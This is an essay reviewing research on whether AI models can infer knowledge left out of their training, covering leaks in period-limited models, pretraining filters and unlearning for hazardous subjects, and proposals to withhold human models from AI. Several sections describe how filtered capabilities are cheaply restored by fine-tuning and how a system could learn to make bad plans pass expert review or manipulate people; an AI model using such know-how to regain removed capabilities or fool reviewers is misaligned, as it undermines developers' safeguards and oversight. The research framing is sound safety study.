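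The network could predict orbits without any notion of force because planets follow ellipses. It only had to fit a curve to the earlier positions and continue it, much as Kepler did. Newton's method needs just the last two positions. If r(t) is the planet's position at time t and Δt is a short interval, then

r(t + Δt) ≈ 2r(t) − r(t − Δt) + a(t)Δt²,

where a is the acceleration due to gravity. The first two terms continue the planet's motion in a straight line, and the third bends it towards the Sun.

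In *From Kepler to Newton*, Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026) got a transformer to learn the gravitational force. The original network divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins and had to learn which bins were neighbours, so they gave theirs ordinary coordinates. They also added noise to the positions during training, which taught it to cope with its own small errors. When it could see only the last two positions, its internal activity encoded the force almost perfectly, but when it could see 100, it encoded the shape of the ellipse almost perfectly and the force less well.

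The network that saw 100 positions also made more accurate long-range predictions, so training for prediction alone may favour Kepler's description over Newton's. Liu and colleagues chose a limit of two positions because they already knew the form of Newton's laws, and they found the force inside the network because they looked for it. Every orbit in their data also had the same central mass, so the network could not have learned how gravity depends on that mass.

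### Models that have read only old books

Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, has proposed a much harder test, which is to train an AI only on what people knew by 1911 and see whether it can arrive at general relativity, as Einstein did in 1915 (*DeepMind CEO*, The Asia Business Daily).

Such a model would have many of the ideas behind general relativity. By 1911 physicists had special relativity and the mathematics of curved spaces, and Einstein had argued that gravity bends light. They also knew that Mercury's orbit did not quite fit Newton's theory, so the model could test its theory against that discrepancy without new observations. The model would still have to think of gravity as the curvature of space and time and find the right equations.

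No model trained on old text had come close to an Einstein-style breakthrough by September 2026, according to Science and Technology Daily's *AI能否实现“爱因斯坦式”的科学突破* (2026). In one attempt, the independent researcher Michael Hla trained a model on text from before 1900, then described experiments to it that had led physicists to quantum theory and relativity. One was the photoelectric effect, in which light knocks electrons out of metal. The model once answered that light breaks up into many independent pulses, which is close to Einstein's idea of light quanta. But it mostly imitated the language of old physics books without making sense of the experiments.

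Even that one good answer is hard to interpret. Max Planck introduced quanta of energy in 1900, and Hla's model card *GPT-1900 Instruct v3 (Safe)* says that the variant behind the physics reasoning models had further training on physics texts from before 1905. Another card, *GPT-1900 D34 Physics CLM (Pre-1900 Only)*, says that the standard base model "includes some post-1900 data" and describes a stricter version. If the answer came from a version trained on the later texts, those texts may have contained a hint.

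The largest model of this kind in April 2026 was talkie, which has 13 billion parameters (adjustable weights). In *Introducing talkie*, Levine, Duvenaud and Radford (2026) trained it on 260 billion tokens (word fragments) from before 1931. They also tested whether models trained on such old text could learn Python, a modern programming language, from a few examples in the prompt. With 100 tries at each problem, the models solved a few simple ones. In one case, the prompt included a function that moves each letter five places forward in the alphabet, and the model wrote one that moves it back by changing a plus sign to a minus. All the other correct programs were similar small changes or single simple lines.

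These models are weak partly because old text is scarce and of poor quality. Software that turns scanned pages into text makes many mistakes, and a model trained on its output did only 30% as well as one trained on human transcriptions with the same amount of computation. Simple cleaning of the text raised this to 70%. Levine and colleagues estimate that they could collect more than a trillion tokens, enough to train a model about as capable as the original ChatGPT of 2022. Such a model would still be far weaker than the leading models of 2026.

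### Later text leaks in

The model talkie has learned some facts from after the period its training data was meant to cover, including details of the Second World War, the United Nations and the division of Germany. An earlier version could list laws that Franklin Roosevelt signed as president. Such facts can enter the training data through modern introductions to old books and through wrong dates in library catalogues.

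Luo, Shinnick and colleagues (2026), in *A Language Model from 1913*, traced two leaks in their model, TypewriterLM. It had learned about the founding of Czechoslovakia in 1918 and the US Civil Rights Act of 1964 because the catalogue dated some long-running series by the year they began, so a volume from the 1960s could pass as text from before 1913. To avoid further leaks when training the model to follow instructions, they used responses made almost entirely of words from an old source passage. Hla's GPT-1900, in contrast, learned from responses that a modern model wrote freely.

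Luo and colleagues asked several such models about 1,744 historical events. By a strict standard, at most 0.1% of answers about events after a model's cut-off showed knowledge of them. But the models also recalled few events from before their cut-offs. The best version of talkie recalled 34.5% of them, and the best version of TypewriterLM recalled 6.2%. Models that recall so little of their training data may also contain leaked facts that the questions didn't reveal.

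TypewriterLM was also weak at basic science. It answered 43% of a set of easy school science questions correctly, when guessing would get about 25%. A modern model with about half as many parameters got 77%. TypewriterLM's failure to discover relativity would therefore be weak evidence that a better reasoner with the same books couldn't discover it.

Another way to look for leaks is to measure how well the model predicts a text. If its training data ended in 1840, it should predict accounts of later events less accurately. *Lüshi-1840* (2026) tested a model of classical Chinese this way, using histories that describe events year by year. The model's predictions did get worse for later events, but so did those of other models trained on older text, including one whose training collection contained the test history itself. Worse predictions therefore don't prove that the training data had a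 clean cut-off.

Researchers can avoid using old text by asking current models about results published after their training ended. *Scientific reasoning does not reliably translate into scientific forecasting in frontier AI* (2026) found that good scientific reasoning does not always help models forecast results. To check for leaks, the study had a language model search each answer for the exact name of anything released after the cut-off, counting only names the tested model could not have invented independently. This avoids treating a good guess as a leak, but a model that had read about a result could pass if its answer left out the name.

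### Could a language model make Einstein's leap?

In *LLMs can't jump* (2026), Tom Zahavy, a researcher at Google DeepMind, argues that better data would not be enough. He accepts that a modern language model could plausibly derive general relativity's consequences from Einstein's assumptions. But he argues that the model could not have deduced the assumptions themselves, because deduction starts from them, or found them as patterns in the data, because there was too little data. He concludes that Einstein needed abduction, the invention of a new explanation, and that language models are structurally incapable of the leap this involves.

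The evidence so far shows that machines can do some abduction, though in far smaller steps than Einstein's. AI-Newton invented a form of energy to explain why an old rule failed, but its designers had built in a procedure for repairing failed rules. ARIA's agents used language models to propose rules for worlds absent from the models' training data, and some of those rules were right.

A model that proposes new ideas also needs some way to tell good ones from bad ones. *Tracing the Scientific Discovery Capacity of LLMs to Their Training Data* (2026) studies this with an old method for estimating how much remains unseen. If ten of a birdwatcher's 100 sightings are of species seen only once, the chance that the next bird is a new species is about 10/100. Similarly, the share of facts that appear only once in a model's training text can indicate how many facts the text leaves out. True statements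 missing from the text are possible discoveries, but the paper finds that even a small set of plausible conjectures includes false ones.

### New theorems

In mathematics, a proof can confirm a machine's answer. Researchers can also choose unsolved problems, so that no published text contains the answer. AlphaZero had already worked out chess strategy from the rules alone, and in 2026 AI models answered questions that mathematicians had been unable to answer for decades.

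One was a question Paul Erdős asked in 1946: among n points in a plane, how many pairs can be exactly one unit apart? A 10-by-10 grid with one unit between neighbours has 180 such pairs. Shrinking the grid to a fifth of its width raises the number to 268, because points that were five units apart are now one unit apart. These pairs are either five steps apart along a row or column, or three steps apart in one direction and four in the other, since 3² + 4² = 5².

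Erdős conjectured that for large n, no arrangement of n points in the plane could have many more pairs exactly one unit apart than a well-chosen grid. More precisely, for any positive δ, however small, the number of such pairs should eventually stay below n^(1+δ). In May 2026 an internal OpenAI model disproved this, so for some fixed positive δ there are arbitrarily large sets of n points with more than n^(1+δ) such pairs. The Decoder reported that month that nine outside mathematicians had verified the proof.

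Sendhil Mullainathan, one of the researchers on the orbit study, called the disproof a real conceptual advance, Science and Technology Daily reports. He said the model introduced some small new abstractions rather than simply trying one possibility after another. He added that it also combined ideas already in the mathematical literature and did not make a leap like Einstein's.

The proof of the Riemann hypothesis that Levent Alpöge found with Claude in November 2026 settled an even older question. One of its consequences concerns π(x), the number of primes up to x. In 1976 Lowell Schoenfeld showed that if the hypothesis is true, then for x of at least 2,657,

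|π(x) − li(x)| < √x ln x / (8π),

where li(x) is a standard estimate of the number of primes, and the π on the right is the usual 3.14159. For x = 10¹⁰⁰, the estimate is about 4.4 × 10⁹⁷ and the error is less than 10⁵¹, so the estimate is accurate to about 46 digits. Nobody could ever count those primes one by one.

Both results show that AI can find important, previously unknown consequences of axioms. The models had more than the axioms to work from, since they could draw on centuries of mathematics and Alpöge guided Claude's approach. Still, the results suggest that removing a theorem from the training data would not reliably stop a strong model from proving it, at least if the data still included the rest of mathematics.

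We shouldn't expect the same of facts about the world. Science 2.0's *AI Cannot "Solve" Quantum Gravity Or All Of Physics* (2026), by a theoretical physicist who has helped train AI models, points out that a consistent theory may describe a universe that isn't ours. An AI could propose a better theory of quantum gravity, for example, but experiments would still have to test it.

### An enzyme system in a DNA database

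In September 2026 Anthropic reported a discovery in biology that depended on observations other people had already made. About 950 Claude agents searched databases of DNA for interesting reverse transcriptases, enzymes that copy RNA into DNA. According to Scripps News' *Anthropic's 'Claude-led' CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy*, they spent 21 hours on this, picked out 3,500 enzymes and narrowed these down to 20. One agent noticed that the gene for an unusual enzyme was beside a repeating pattern of DNA, a feature CRISPR also has.

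Anthropic named the new system ART, for array-associated reverse transcriptases. It acknowledged that earlier research had already identified the enzyme and claimed only to have recognised the pattern beside it, according to NDTV's *Did AI Discover A New Gene-Editing Tool?*

This pattern exists because of the evolutionary history of certain viruses, and the agents could find it because biologists had collected and sequenced the viruses' DNA. Claude did not derive it from chemistry. The agents also did not learn from the database what the system does. As of October, nobody knew, and nobody had shown that it could edit genes.

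It is also unclear who found the pattern first. Mario Rodríguez Mestre, a computational biologist at the University of Copenhagen, said that he and his colleagues had studied the enzymes for four years and found the associated RNA more than a year earlier. They had not published the discovery but had shared key findings with Claude while using it to write code and draft manuscripts, according to The Irish Times' *Did Anthropic’s artificial intelligence really make a scientific discovery on its own?* (2026). Mestre worried that Anthropic had used this material to train later models. Anthropic replied that it had not trained Claude on users' conversations and that its molecular biology team could not see them.

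The Insider's Russian-language article *«Открытые» ИИ Anthropic ферменты биолог Марио Родригес Местре четыре года изучал* reports that Mestre's group analysed data from the same 2022 experiment that Anthropic says its AI found independently. Two careful searches of the same data could easily turn up the same pattern, so the similarity of the two findings is not strong evidence of copying. People may also have guided the AI's search, and Anthropic did not publish the exact prompts.

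Outsiders can't settle the question, because they can't inspect what Claude was trained on. *LLMs, Reasoning and Plagiarism* (2026) cites earlier work showing that without such access, nobody can distinguish reasoning from memory. Unsolved problems in mathematics only partly avoid this difficulty. When OpenAI announced a solution to another famous problem in September, a mathematician said he had been using the company's AI to work on it for some time. OpenAI denied having seen his work, according to Live Science.

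## What do models still know about a subject removed from their training?

Outsiders can't tell whether Claude reasoned or remembered, but researchers who train a model can control its training data. They usually train two models that differ only in whether their data covered a certain subject, and compare the models' knowledge. The subject they remove is called the forget domain, and everything they want the model to keep is called the retain domain. Many of these experiments remove a harmless subject, such as medicine or a programming language, as a stand-in for a hazardous one.

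### How a filter works

O'Brien and colleagues' filter starts with a list of technical terms that a language model drew from 24,453 scientific documents on the subject being removed. A small neural network scores each training document that contains at least two of those terms, and the filter removes the documents that score too high. The scoring keeps harmless articles that happen to mention pathogens, for example. A stricter version skips the scoring and removes every document with two or more terms, which came to 8.42% of the pretraining documents. Even the two-step version used less than 1% of the computing power needed to train the model.

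Strict filters delete a lot of useful text. Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025) report in *Beyond Data Filtering* that O'Brien's filter caught 98% of the documents it was meant to catch, but that more than half of what it flagged was harmless.

Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, reduced this waste by removing individual tokens instead of whole documents. They chose to remove medicine and keep related subjects such as biology. Their classifier uses the text on both sides of each token, because a word like "virus" can refer to a disease or a computer program. In the most thorough version, a blank replaces each medical token, and the model never learns to predict what was there. A news article that mentions a disease once can then stay in the training data with only its medical words blanked out.

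### What the filtered models knew

O'Brien and colleagues trained several models with 6.9 billion parameters on 550 billion tokens each, with and without filtering the hazardous subject out of the data. They tested the models on multiple-choice questions about biology related to that subject. Such tests can overstate what a model knows, because always choosing the longest of the four answers would have scored 46% on the original version. The researchers therefore dropped questions that other models could answer from the options alone. They also ran a version in which the model rated each answer without seeing the others. In that version, the filtered models did no better than chance, while their general knowledge was as good as that of the unfiltered models.

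These models lacked facts about the subject, but they could still use passages on it when a prompt included them, so they had kept the vocabulary and reading ability to understand such text.

Rathi and Radford trained models of 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters, with and without filtering, and compared the computing power needed to predict medical text equally well. At the largest size, the model trained without medical tokens did only as well as an unfiltered model trained with about one 7,000th of the computing power. Removing whole documents instead had a smaller effect, equivalent to training with about one 30th of the computing power. The amount of training text grew in proportion to model size, so computing power grew roughly with the square of model size. By that rule, the 1.8-billion-parameter model performed like an unfiltered model of about 21 million parameters after token filtering,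 and like one of about 330 million after document filtering.

The filtered models scored close to chance on two sets of medical exam questions, and token-level filtering also made them slightly worse at biology. Their written answers were often nonsense, such as one that began, "Bone cysts are a type of bacteria".

A filter can also leave most of a subject in place. In *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*, Chen, Tucker and colleagues at Anthropic (2025) reduced a model's score on questions about hazardous subjects from 33.7% to 30.8%. Guessing would get 25%, so the model kept two thirds of its advantage over guessing, though some of that may have come from test-taking tricks rather than knowledge. The researchers also tried adding a second classifier, which had done best on their artificial examples of harmful and harmless text. On real training data, the combination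 slightly raised the model's score on hazardous subjects.

### What protein models inferred about viruses

Medical exams are a poor test of inference because they include many names and conventions that nobody could derive. Proteins are a better test because the same physics and chemistry govern all of them. A model that has learned how proteins work in general might predict the behaviour of a kind that was not in its training data.

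In *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026) tested this with viral proteins. A protein language model trains on sequences of amino acids instead of text, and learns to predict hidden amino acids. The researchers trained models with 8 million to 3 billion parameters, some on a full collection of proteins and others on the same collection without the viral ones. Their broadest filter also removed non-viral proteins that closely resemble viral ones, and cut 4.8% of the collection in total.

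One of their tests was to predict the effects of mutations. The model scores a mutation by comparing the probabilities it gives to the new amino acid and the original one at that position:

score = log p(new) − log p(original).

A low score suggests the mutation is harmful. Maiwald and colleagues compared the model's ranking of mutations with rankings from laboratory measurements. They used a correlation that is 1 when the two rankings agree perfectly and 0 when they are unrelated.

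The correlation for viral proteins rose by 0.196 from the smallest to the largest unfiltered model, but by only 0.071, or 36% as much, among models trained without viral proteins. For non-viral proteins, the filtered models gained 99% as much as the unfiltered ones. The 36% is uncertain (95% confidence interval 13% to 60%) because it depends on only 31 sets of viral measurements. The filtered models were also still trained on non-viral proteins that resemble viral ones, so they may have learned partly from near-copies rather than from general principles.

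Filtering harmed predictions of a viral protein's stability less than predictions of its fitness, meaning how well the protein does its job. This roughly fits the distinction between laws and accidents, because whether a protein holds its shape depends largely on physics that applies to every protein, while its fitness also depends on what its job is and on the history of the virus and its hosts. Filtering also had little effect on predictions of which amino acids touch in the folded protein. The largest model's accuracy on viral proteins fell by 2.8 percentage points on this task.

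Filtering the training data mostly worsened predictions about a single family of viruses, and it hardly changed the mutation predictions for some other families. The unfiltered models had been best at predicting sequences from that one family, so filtering could lower performance most there. When a filtered model does almost as well as an unfiltered one, the reason may therefore be that the unfiltered model had also learned little about the subject, rather than that the filtered model inferred what it had not seen.

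The models also learned little about one viral family from others. When Maiwald and colleagues removed only some families from the training data, a 650-million-parameter model got worse mainly on those families. A filter that removed 42 times as many entries did only about 1.6 times as much overall damage to viral predictions.

The researchers also fine-tuned their largest models on laboratory measurements of non-viral proteins. This raised one filtered model's average correlation on viral proteins from 0.141 to 0.214, closing 63% of its gap with the original unfiltered model, even though its training data had excluded both viral proteins and their close relatives. So the filtered model could predict more about viral proteins than the first tests showed. But the same fine-tuning also improved the unfiltered model, which stayed 0.091 ahead. On a separate collection of viral measurements, fine-tuning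 closed only 33% of the gap between the filtered model and the original unfiltered one.

Maiwald and colleagues trained each model only once and used a single type of network. They also trained for less time than that network type's original developers did. The gap was still growing when they stopped training.

### Chess models that never saw a check

Marosi and Antal (2026), in *General progress substitutes for specific training data in language models*, ran a similar test in chess, where the answers follow from the rules. They trained models on the moves of games in which neither player was ever in check, then gave them positions in which a player was in check. A player in check must move the king to safety, capture the attacking piece or block the attack. The models had seen how each piece moves and captures, but never an attack on a king.

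When the researchers considered only legal replies, these models ranked the human player's choice first in 65–68% of games, compared with 68–71% for models trained on ordinary games. The filtered models' ability to pick good moves therefore transferred almost completely.

The filtered models were worse at telling which moves were legal. Marosi and Antal tested the same two moves in pairs of positions, where only the first move was legal in one position and only the second in the other. A model that ignored the rest of the board could never choose correctly in both. The smallest filtered model, with 9.7 million parameters, got both right in 65% of the pairs, and one with 163 million got both right in 78%. Models trained on ordinary games did so in 93–97%.

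In another experiment, models could read the replies to check but learned to predict only a share f of them. Marosi and Antal describe the results with a simple formula. If odds(f) is the odds that the model escapes from check legally rather than leaving its king under attack, then

odds(f) = f × odds(1) + (1 − f) × odds(0).

Suppose the odds are 20 to 1 for a model trained on every reply and 2 to 1 for a model trained on none. Training on a tenth of the replies would give 0.1 × 20 + 0.9 × 2, or 3.8 to 1. The part that doesn't depend on f comes from the rest of chess. The formula closely matched the results for check and for a language model learning the capitals of countries. In most other subjects, the researchers needed to fit an extra number.

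As the models improved at the rest of chess, the ratio of odds(0) to odds(1) fell from about 13% to about 1.4%. Models trained on replies to check gained much more from general progress than models trained on none. Similarly, the filtered protein models improved as they grew, but the unfiltered ones improved faster, so the gap widened.

### How quickly a missing subject comes back

A model that fails a test on a subject may still have worked out most of it, in which case a little training on the subject should supply the rest. When Marosi and Antal restored the missing replies to their chess models' training, the best-trained models reached a set level of skill with 0.1–0.8% of the tokens that a new model would have needed. The figure was 3–7.5% when it included a short warm-up period that contained none of the restored replies.

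Marosi and Antal tested whether the models had simply become better at learning anything. They taught the models an artificial rule that swapped the labels of the correct moves in a fixed, scrambled way. New models learned the true and scrambled rules at about the same speed, but the models that already knew the rest of chess needed 2.4 to 16 times as many tokens for the scrambled rule as for the true one. Much of what they needed for the true rule was therefore already in their weights.

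Even capitals, which are accidents of history, were quick to learn. A 7-billion-parameter language model had read text that named capitals, but its training had skipped the words that stated them. When the researchers restored those words to its training at the latest stage they tested, the model needed less than 2% of the tokens required to learn the capitals from scratch. It needed 12 times as many tokens to learn a scrambled list of capitals as to learn the real one. Ordinary text contains many clues to the real list, such as reports about parliaments and embassies.

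A more realistic experiment removed 97% of the text about the Rust programming language from the training data of another 7-billion-parameter model. This model predicted Rust terms with 52% accuracy, compared with 76% for an unfiltered model that was equally good at other text. When training continued on unfiltered data, the filtered model closed half of the gap with 2.1% of the tokens the unfiltered model had needed to reach the same accuracy. Before this additional training, 18% of the Rust functions the filtered model wrote compiled, compared with 45% for the unfiltered model. After the filtered model trained on 13% as many tokens as it had already read, the figures were 37% and 41%.

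Other researchers have measured how much fine-tuning a filtered model needs to match an unfiltered one of the same size. For the protein models, training on the removed families restored nearly all of the lost performance. Maiwald and colleagues put the computing cost at no more than $79, even for the largest model.

Removed knowledge was harder to restore in O'Brien's language models. They resisted fine-tuning on the removed subject for up to 10,000 steps and about 300 million tokens, more than ten times as long as models with earlier safeguards. But Marosi and Antal point out that this is only 0.055% of the models' pretraining data. Maiwald and colleagues estimate that one such run costs about $50 for someone who already has suitable data. Getting the data may be a larger obstacle, since the texts and test questions in O'Brien's experiments came from a project that cost more than $200,000.

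Studies differ on whether larger models are easier to restore. Rathi and Radford found that larger models needed a smaller share of their pretraining tokens to catch up, while Maiwald and colleagues found that they needed a larger share. These results conflict less than they seem to, because Rathi and Radford's larger models were trained on more text, so a smaller share of it could still be more tokens. Maiwald and colleagues' protein models were all trained on the same amount of data, and the larger ones learned faster in fine-tuning but had a wider gap to close. Marosi and Antal found that better models needed less data to reach a fixed level of skill.

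Developers can make relearning slower. In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) filtered out medical documents and also used some of them at regular intervals during pretraining to make the model worse at predicting medical text. At about a billion parameters, this model needed 20 times as much medical text to catch up with an unfiltered model as one trained with filtering alone. The amount was still small, at 2.09 million tokens, or about 0.01% of the size of its pretraining data.

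### When the filter misses something

Models can learn so much from a little text that a filter's mistakes matter. Shilov and colleagues trained small models on children's stories in English and Spanish and tried to filter out the Spanish. When the filter missed even a few Spanish stories, the models became noticeably better at Spanish. Rathi and Radford likewise found that a small increase in labelling errors made their filter much less effective.

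Shilov and colleagues studied an alternative to filtering called knowledge localization, which reserves part of the network for the forget domain. Text that the classifier assigns to that domain can change only the reserved weights, which the developers delete after training. When the forget domain was Spanish, stories that the classifier missed still mostly changed the reserved weights, so labeling mistakes did less harm than with filtering.

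They also used this method to remove biology from a model with 254 million parameters trained on Wikipedia. It removed more biology than filtering did for the same loss of general knowledge, but slowed training by 6%. The model then needed 92 million tokens of biology to catch up, as many as a strictly filtered model needed. A model treated with a method that tries to remove knowledge after training needed only 13 million. Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, developed a version with several removable parts, which lets a developer give different users different abilities without training a separate model for each. For five combinations of abilities, training this version took a fifth as much compute as filtering.

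OpenAI's GPT-2 is an earlier example of learning from traces. Its developers removed non-English web pages, but some of the remaining pages quoted a sentence or two of French, which added up to about 10 megabytes in 40 gigabytes of text. The model still learned some basic French and could translate it into English to a limited extent. It could not have derived French from first principles, because the meanings of French words are contingent facts.

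Examples that the filter missed may not explain everything a model can still do after filtering. *No Safe Dose* (2026) found that image generators still produced some unsafe images after the researchers removed every training image that any of their checks flagged as suspicious. Image generators can combine elements from many pictures, so these models may have combined parts of harmless images into something that no training image showed.

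### Piecing together scattered hints

A filter that works on one document at a time can also miss a fact that no single document contains but many documents together imply. A model does out-of-context reasoning when it infers such a fact during training and answers without seeing those documents again. *Simple Mechanistic Explanations for Out-Of-Context Reasoning* (2025) traces the idea to a 2023 study by Berglund and colleagues. It reports that they fine-tuned a model on descriptions of Pangolin, a fictional chatbot that speaks German, and that the model answered in German when they asked it to play Pangolin.

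Treutlein, Choi and colleagues (2024), in *Connecting the Dots*, went further by not stating the fact at all. They referred to Paris only as "City 50337" and fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-3.5 on thousands of statements about it, such as that it is 16,900 kilometres from Sydney. Each statement gave only the distance or direction to a known city at least 2,000 kilometres away, so none identified Paris by itself. Two exact distances usually leave two possible points on the globe, and a third can show which is right.

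The researchers then asked the model to name the city, without showing it any distances or letting it reason step by step. It was right 56% of the time on average across Paris and four other hidden cities. It could also use what it had inferred to answer questions about typical food, giving the correct dish a probability of 57% on average, even when the alternatives came from neighbouring countries.

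In another task, the model saw pairs of numbers, such as 19 and 6, and had to work out the function that related them, in this case dividing by three and rounding down. It could write correct definitions for most of the simple functions but struggled with more complicated ones. It beat the baseline by only 6% when it had to apply one function to the result of another, and by 20% when it had to add or subtract functions.

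In a harder version, each set of examples came from one of two unnamed functions, and the model had to identify both. GPT-3.5 usually failed but did better than chance. In a task with biased coins, the researchers could usually tell from the models' answers whether a coin landed heads 70% or 80% of the time, but the models rarely gave the right figure with confidence. GPT-4 did better than GPT-3.5 on all four tasks that both models attempted.

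The models did worse when the researchers put up to 200 of the training examples in the prompt instead of fine-tuning on them, again without step-by-step reasoning. This suggests that the fine-tuned models had worked out the hidden facts during fine-tuning, rather than from remembered examples when they answered.

However, GPT-3.5 already knew about Paris, including where it is and what people eat there, and only had to work out that an unfamiliar label referred to it. A filter for a whole subject tries to remove that kind of background knowledge too. The model was also trained on about 5,000 statements about each hidden city and little else, whereas hints in ordinary training data would be rare and mixed with unrelated text. Treutlein and colleagues thought the models of 2024 were unlikely to piece together hazardous knowledge from such hints.

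Later studies found related abilities. In 2025, Betley and colleagues fine-tuned models to choose risky options, and the models then described themselves as risk-takers. *Out-of-Context Abduction* (2025) reports that models can also use facts from earlier training to interpret examples of behaviour. But these experiments also used training data that researchers had designed for the purpose. In August 2026, *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* still listed it as an open question whether unsafe capabilities can emerge in practice from data that has passed a filter.

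### Deducing facts that a model has "unlearned"

Unlearning means trying to remove a fact from a trained model instead of filtering it out of the training data. *Evaluating Deep Unlearning in Large Language Models* points out that this can fail even if the model no longer states the fact. Suppose a model knows that Ana is Ben's mother and Ben is Cara's father. If a developer removes only the fact that Ana is Cara's grandmother, the model can still deduce it from the other two.

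*Evaluating Deep Unlearning in Large Language Models* (2024) calls such unlearning superficial. It counts a fact as deeply unlearned only if the fact cannot be deduced from the remaining facts using a given set of rules. In the example, the developer would also have to remove one of the two facts about Ben. Ideally, the developer would remove as few other facts as possible.

A fact can have many such supports. *Leak-Resistant Unlearning* (2026) tests six kinds of reasoning that might lead back to a removed fact, such as following a chain of facts or applying a general rule to a particular case. *Making LLMs Truly Forget* (2026) cites earlier findings that removed facts can survive through their logical connections to other facts, and looks for the supporting facts that a developer also needs to remove. A fact about a family tree may have only a few supports, but the supports for a fact in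 a natural science may include much of general physics and chemistry, which a developer would want the model to keep.

Unlearning often hides knowledge without erasing it, so a model that produces an "unlearned" fact may be recalling it rather than deducing it. Marosi and Antal used an unlearning method to make chess models forget how to escape from check, then resumed training on data that contained no replies to check. Within 12 steps, the models gave 81–91% of the relevant probability to legal escapes. Models that had never learned to escape improved by less than 3 percentage points. Models trained on filtered data provide a better test of inference, since they are less likely to retain an answer they once learned.

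### Would a stronger reasoner do better?

The language models in these filtering experiments had at most about 7 billion parameters. Most of the tests used predictions or short answers, so the models had little chance to reason. The protein models did no step-by-step reasoning. The widening gap shows that larger models learned less about a missing subject from related data than they would have from the subject itself. It doesn't show how much a model could infer if it spent hours on a problem, ran calculations and checked its results.

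Rathi and Radford suggest that the benefit of filtering could grow with model size at first and then shrink, because a sufficiently capable model might master a subject from a few passages that the filter missed or a few examples in the prompt. They did not test this, and called for experiments on models with more than 7 billion parameters. Even then, they expect filtering to remain useful, because the model would have to reason at length about the removed subject, making misuse easier for a monitoring system to detect.

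A direct test would train a large model on data with the subject filtered out, limit its reasoning training to permitted subjects, and compare it with an otherwise identical model trained on unfiltered data, giving both increasing time to think. The test would need separate questions about facts that follow from general science and about contingent facts, which can't be derived from it. If more thinking time closed the gap only on the first kind, the filtered model would probably be re-deriving the missing science. If the gap also closed on contingent facts that the model couldn't look up, the filter had probably missed some material about the subject.

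## Could an agent kept ignorant of people work out what people are like?

Developers usually filter out a narrow subject, but some researchers have proposed withholding the much broader subject of people. Ramana Kumar of DeepMind and Scott Garrabrant of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute made the case in *Thoughts on Human Models* (2019). By a "human model" they mean whatever a system learns about how people think, what they want and what they approve of. They called for more work on building capable systems that don't need one.

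In 2020 Evan Hubinger, an AI safety researcher, described a simple version called STEM AI, after science, technology, engineering and mathematics. Developers would train a system only on abstract problems in those subjects and inspect its internals to check that it wasn't modeling anything else.

### Why leave people out?

Kumar and Garrabrant's first reason concerns how people check a system's work. Suppose experts review a system's plan for a new city's transit network before anyone builds it. A plan that looks good to them is more likely to be good if the system knows only about transport, because a system that has learned what people approve of may produce a plan that looks better than it is. Kumar and Garrabrant compare this to an exam, which measures knowledge less well when students have practised on past papers instead of studying the subject.

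Suppose half of a system's plans are good, and all the good ones pass expert review. If 10% of the bad plans also pass, a plan that passes is good with probability 0.5 / (0.5 + 0.05), or about 91%. If the system has learned to make 80% of its bad plans look good to the experts, that probability falls to 0.5 / (0.5 + 0.4), or about 56%.

Keeping an agent ignorant of people would not completely solve this problem. If developers keep fixing or replacing systems whose plans look bad, they may end up with one whose bad plans look good to them. Kumar and Garrabrant expect this effect to be weaker because it occurs only when developers change the system.

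A system without a human model would also find it harder to manipulate people, since manipulation requires predicting which mistakes people make and how they react. Bugs might do less harm too. An error that reversed the goal of a puzzle-solving system would make it try to fail at puzzles, while the same error in a system that aims to satisfy human preferences could make it work against those preferences. Kumar and Garrabrant also worry that a very detailed model of a person might itself be able to suffer.

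### What it would cost

Kumar and Garrabrant admit that it isn't obvious how to use such a system well. People usually describe what they want in vague terms, and a system that knows about people can fill in the rest. If the system lacks that knowledge, somebody has to specify the whole task, and such specifications tend to leave out things that people care about. Hubinger adds that a STEM AI couldn't help with AI safety research, so it might give people the technology to build more powerful AI without making that AI any safer.

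In a 2021 conversation with Garrabrant, Rohin Shah of DeepMind pointed out that if people judge how a system reasons, and not just its results, their judgements give it information about themselves. Shah thought such supervision could make AI much safer, so giving it up would be a serious loss. Garrabrant had less faith in it. He thought researchers might eventually be able to tell whether a system was thinking about physics or about people, but he saw no hope of telling honest thoughts about people from manipulative ones.

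They also discussed how much a system could achieve without learning from people. Shah cited AlphaFold, which works without knowledge of human behaviour. But he expected general reasoning to be much easier to learn from people than from scratch. The AI systems that proved famous theorems in 2026 fit this view, because they were language models trained on an enormous amount of human writing.

### Marks that people leave on their work

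Even purely scientific writing can reveal something about the people who produced it. In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom imagines a superintelligence that has only facts about peptide chemistry, the study of short chains of amino acids. It might infer what instruments the chemists used, how people made those instruments, and something about the brains and societies behind the research. The selection of facts is also evidence, since it depends on what chemists could measure and thought worth recording. Bostrom concludes that it would be imprudent to rely on withholding information as the main safeguard against a superintelligence. Kumar and Garrabrant likewise accept that even abstract puzzles contain some information about the people who designed them.

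Some clues are easy to find. Chemistry tables often give values at 25°C and normal atmospheric pressure, which suggests that the people who wrote them live in roughly those conditions. Base ten has no special mathematical advantage, so its use hints that they have ten of something to count on. If a collection of software includes the time of each change, an agent could see that most programmers stop for several hours in every 24 and do less on two days in seven. If the software has passwords and an undo command, the agent could guess that the programmers keep secrets from each other and make mistakes.

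Developers could delete the times and convert the units, but an agent that knew some biology could also derive a little psychology from theory. According to a rule that the biologist William Hamilton published in 1964, a gene for helping relatives tends to spread when

rB > C,

where C is the cost to the helper, B is the benefit to the relative, and r is how closely the two are related. For full siblings r is one half, so the benefit has to be more than twice the cost. For first cousins r is one eighth, so it has to be more than eight times the cost. An agent could therefore expect an evolved social species to favour close relatives. The rule gives no hint of what its members find funny or whom they trust, and many very different species would satisfy it.

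In *That Alien Message*, Yudkowsky imagines people going much further. The beings who sent the signals spend millennia trying to teach humanity a sign for "rock", and people conclude that the senders aren't very bright. Evolutionary psychologists ask how such slow thinkers could have built a technological civilisation. They decide that the senders probably evolved asexually, with occasional exchanges of genes and brain content, then guess at their psychology and plan how to persuade them. The plan works, but the story is fiction, so its success isn't evidence that such inferences would work in reality. The people in the story also have moving pictures of the senders and a very long time to study them, whereas an agent trained on chemistry tables would have no pictures of chemists.

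### A password and a cat's name

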